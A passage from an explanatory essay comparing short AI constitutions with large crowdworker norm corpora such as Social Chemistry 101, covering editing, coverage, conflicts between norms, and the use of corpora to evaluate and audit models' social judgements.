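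The participants never saw the proposed changes, so nobody checked whether the new wording expressed what they meant. Social Chemistry 101 has an advantage here because its workers wrote the rules themselves. In both companies' projects, staff also made the final decision, either on which statements were out of scope or on which changes to accept.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the current document as a combination of background values and "explicit, legible rules", with a process for changing individual parts. An earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, put the text in the public domain, so other developers can copy and adapt it.

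### A short list and a large corpus

A constitution and a norm corpus both consist of plain-language sentences, but their difference in size affects almost everything people can do with them.

| | Short constitution | Large norm corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | one person can read all of it | about 800 hours for Social Chemistry 101 |
| Editing | one principle per idea, but each affects many answers | each rule affects few answers, but duplicates and paraphrases remain |
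| Coverage | few situations by name | many situations by name, with gaps that are hard to notice |
| Conflict | few enough principles to compare in pairs | too many rules to compare |

A set of n norms contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 95 ideas, that is 4,465 pairs, which one person could check for conflicts in about 12 hours at ten seconds per pair. For 292,000 rules, there are about 43 billion pairs.

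Finding conflicts doesn't resolve them. The consensus rule removed some conflicts from the public constitution because the two groups disagreed about whether a chatbot should put the common good above individual rights. Readers of the finished list can't see that disagreement. Huang and colleagues left conflicts among the remaining principles for the model to settle.

The main weakness of a short list of principles is that it leaves many situations uncovered. Huang and colleagues complained to their two models about a shopper with too many items in the express checkout lane. The model with the public constitution suggested giving the shopper the benefit of the doubt, and the other declined to judge. Neither answer follows clearly from a principle about respect or impartiality. Most crowdworkers would probably have written that it's rude to hold up the express lane. A constitution relies on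 what the model has already learned about queues, and the studies above suggest that this works better for American queues than for most others.

Short principles also leave more room for interpretation. He et al. found that five models often disagreed about what a broad principle requires. Entries from a corpus could serve as worked examples, as court cases do for a statute. If a constitution tells a model to be respectful, a few dozen entries about queues, libraries and sleeping neighbours would give a better idea of what its writers meant, though someone would still have to choose the entries.

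### What corpora are still useful for

Researchers now use crowdworkers' norms more often to test models than to teach them. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) took 450 situations from Social Chemistry 101 in which the workers' rule condemned the action, and asked 871 people how others would react. About 60% of the time, people expected a stranger who saw the violation to do nothing, but they expected this of a friend or relative only 22% of the time. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted too much punishment and too little tolerance. A model that recognises violations well can therefore still give bad advice about whether to say anything.

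A crowdworker had condemned the action in every situation taken from the corpus, but only 78% of the situations counted as socially inappropriate under the new ratings. Some of the original workers may have been unusually strict, and opinions may have changed since 2020. The researchers had also shortened the situations and given the characters names. Whatever the reason for the gap, the old labels alone would have been a poor standard for scoring the models.

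Old corpora are also weaker tests because they have been online for years, and models may have memorised parts of them. Rai and colleagues avoided much of this problem by collecting new answers. Kostiuk and colleagues chose a radio programme partly because its dilemmas existed mainly as sound recordings, so models were less likely to have seen them as text.

A corpus can also preserve disagreement that a model's estimate leaves out. An average rating of 4.5 for kissing at the movies could mean that nearly everyone is lukewarm, or that half the public approves and half is appalled. Asking a model how opinions are distributed is not yet a substitute for asking people. In Rai and colleagues' study, all six models' ratings of how strongly people would feel were more concentrated than people's own ratings. Social Chemistry 101 is a modest record of disagreement. The individual votes from Polis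 are a better one, because many people voted on the same statements, including those the constitution left out.

The strongest remaining use for a corpus is as a standard for audits. An auditor who checks one model's judgements with another model will miss the errors they share. If both models rate mumbling at the movies as very rude, the auditor will find nothing wrong. Researchers needed a survey of people to find that error, and another to find that models default to their own version of American norms.

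For such a standard, having many ratings per norm matters more than having many norms. With 40 ratings of a scenario and a standard deviation of 2 points, sampling error will rarely shift the average by more than about 0.6. The four models' errors about kissing at the movies were all larger than that. With a single rating, the margin is almost 4 points on a scale of 9, so an auditor could not tell whether the model was mistaken or the crowdworker was unusual. The American survey needed fewer than 28,000 ratings to cover its 555 scenarios. That is about a tenth of the number of rules in Social Chemistry 101, which makes such a survey practical to repeat.
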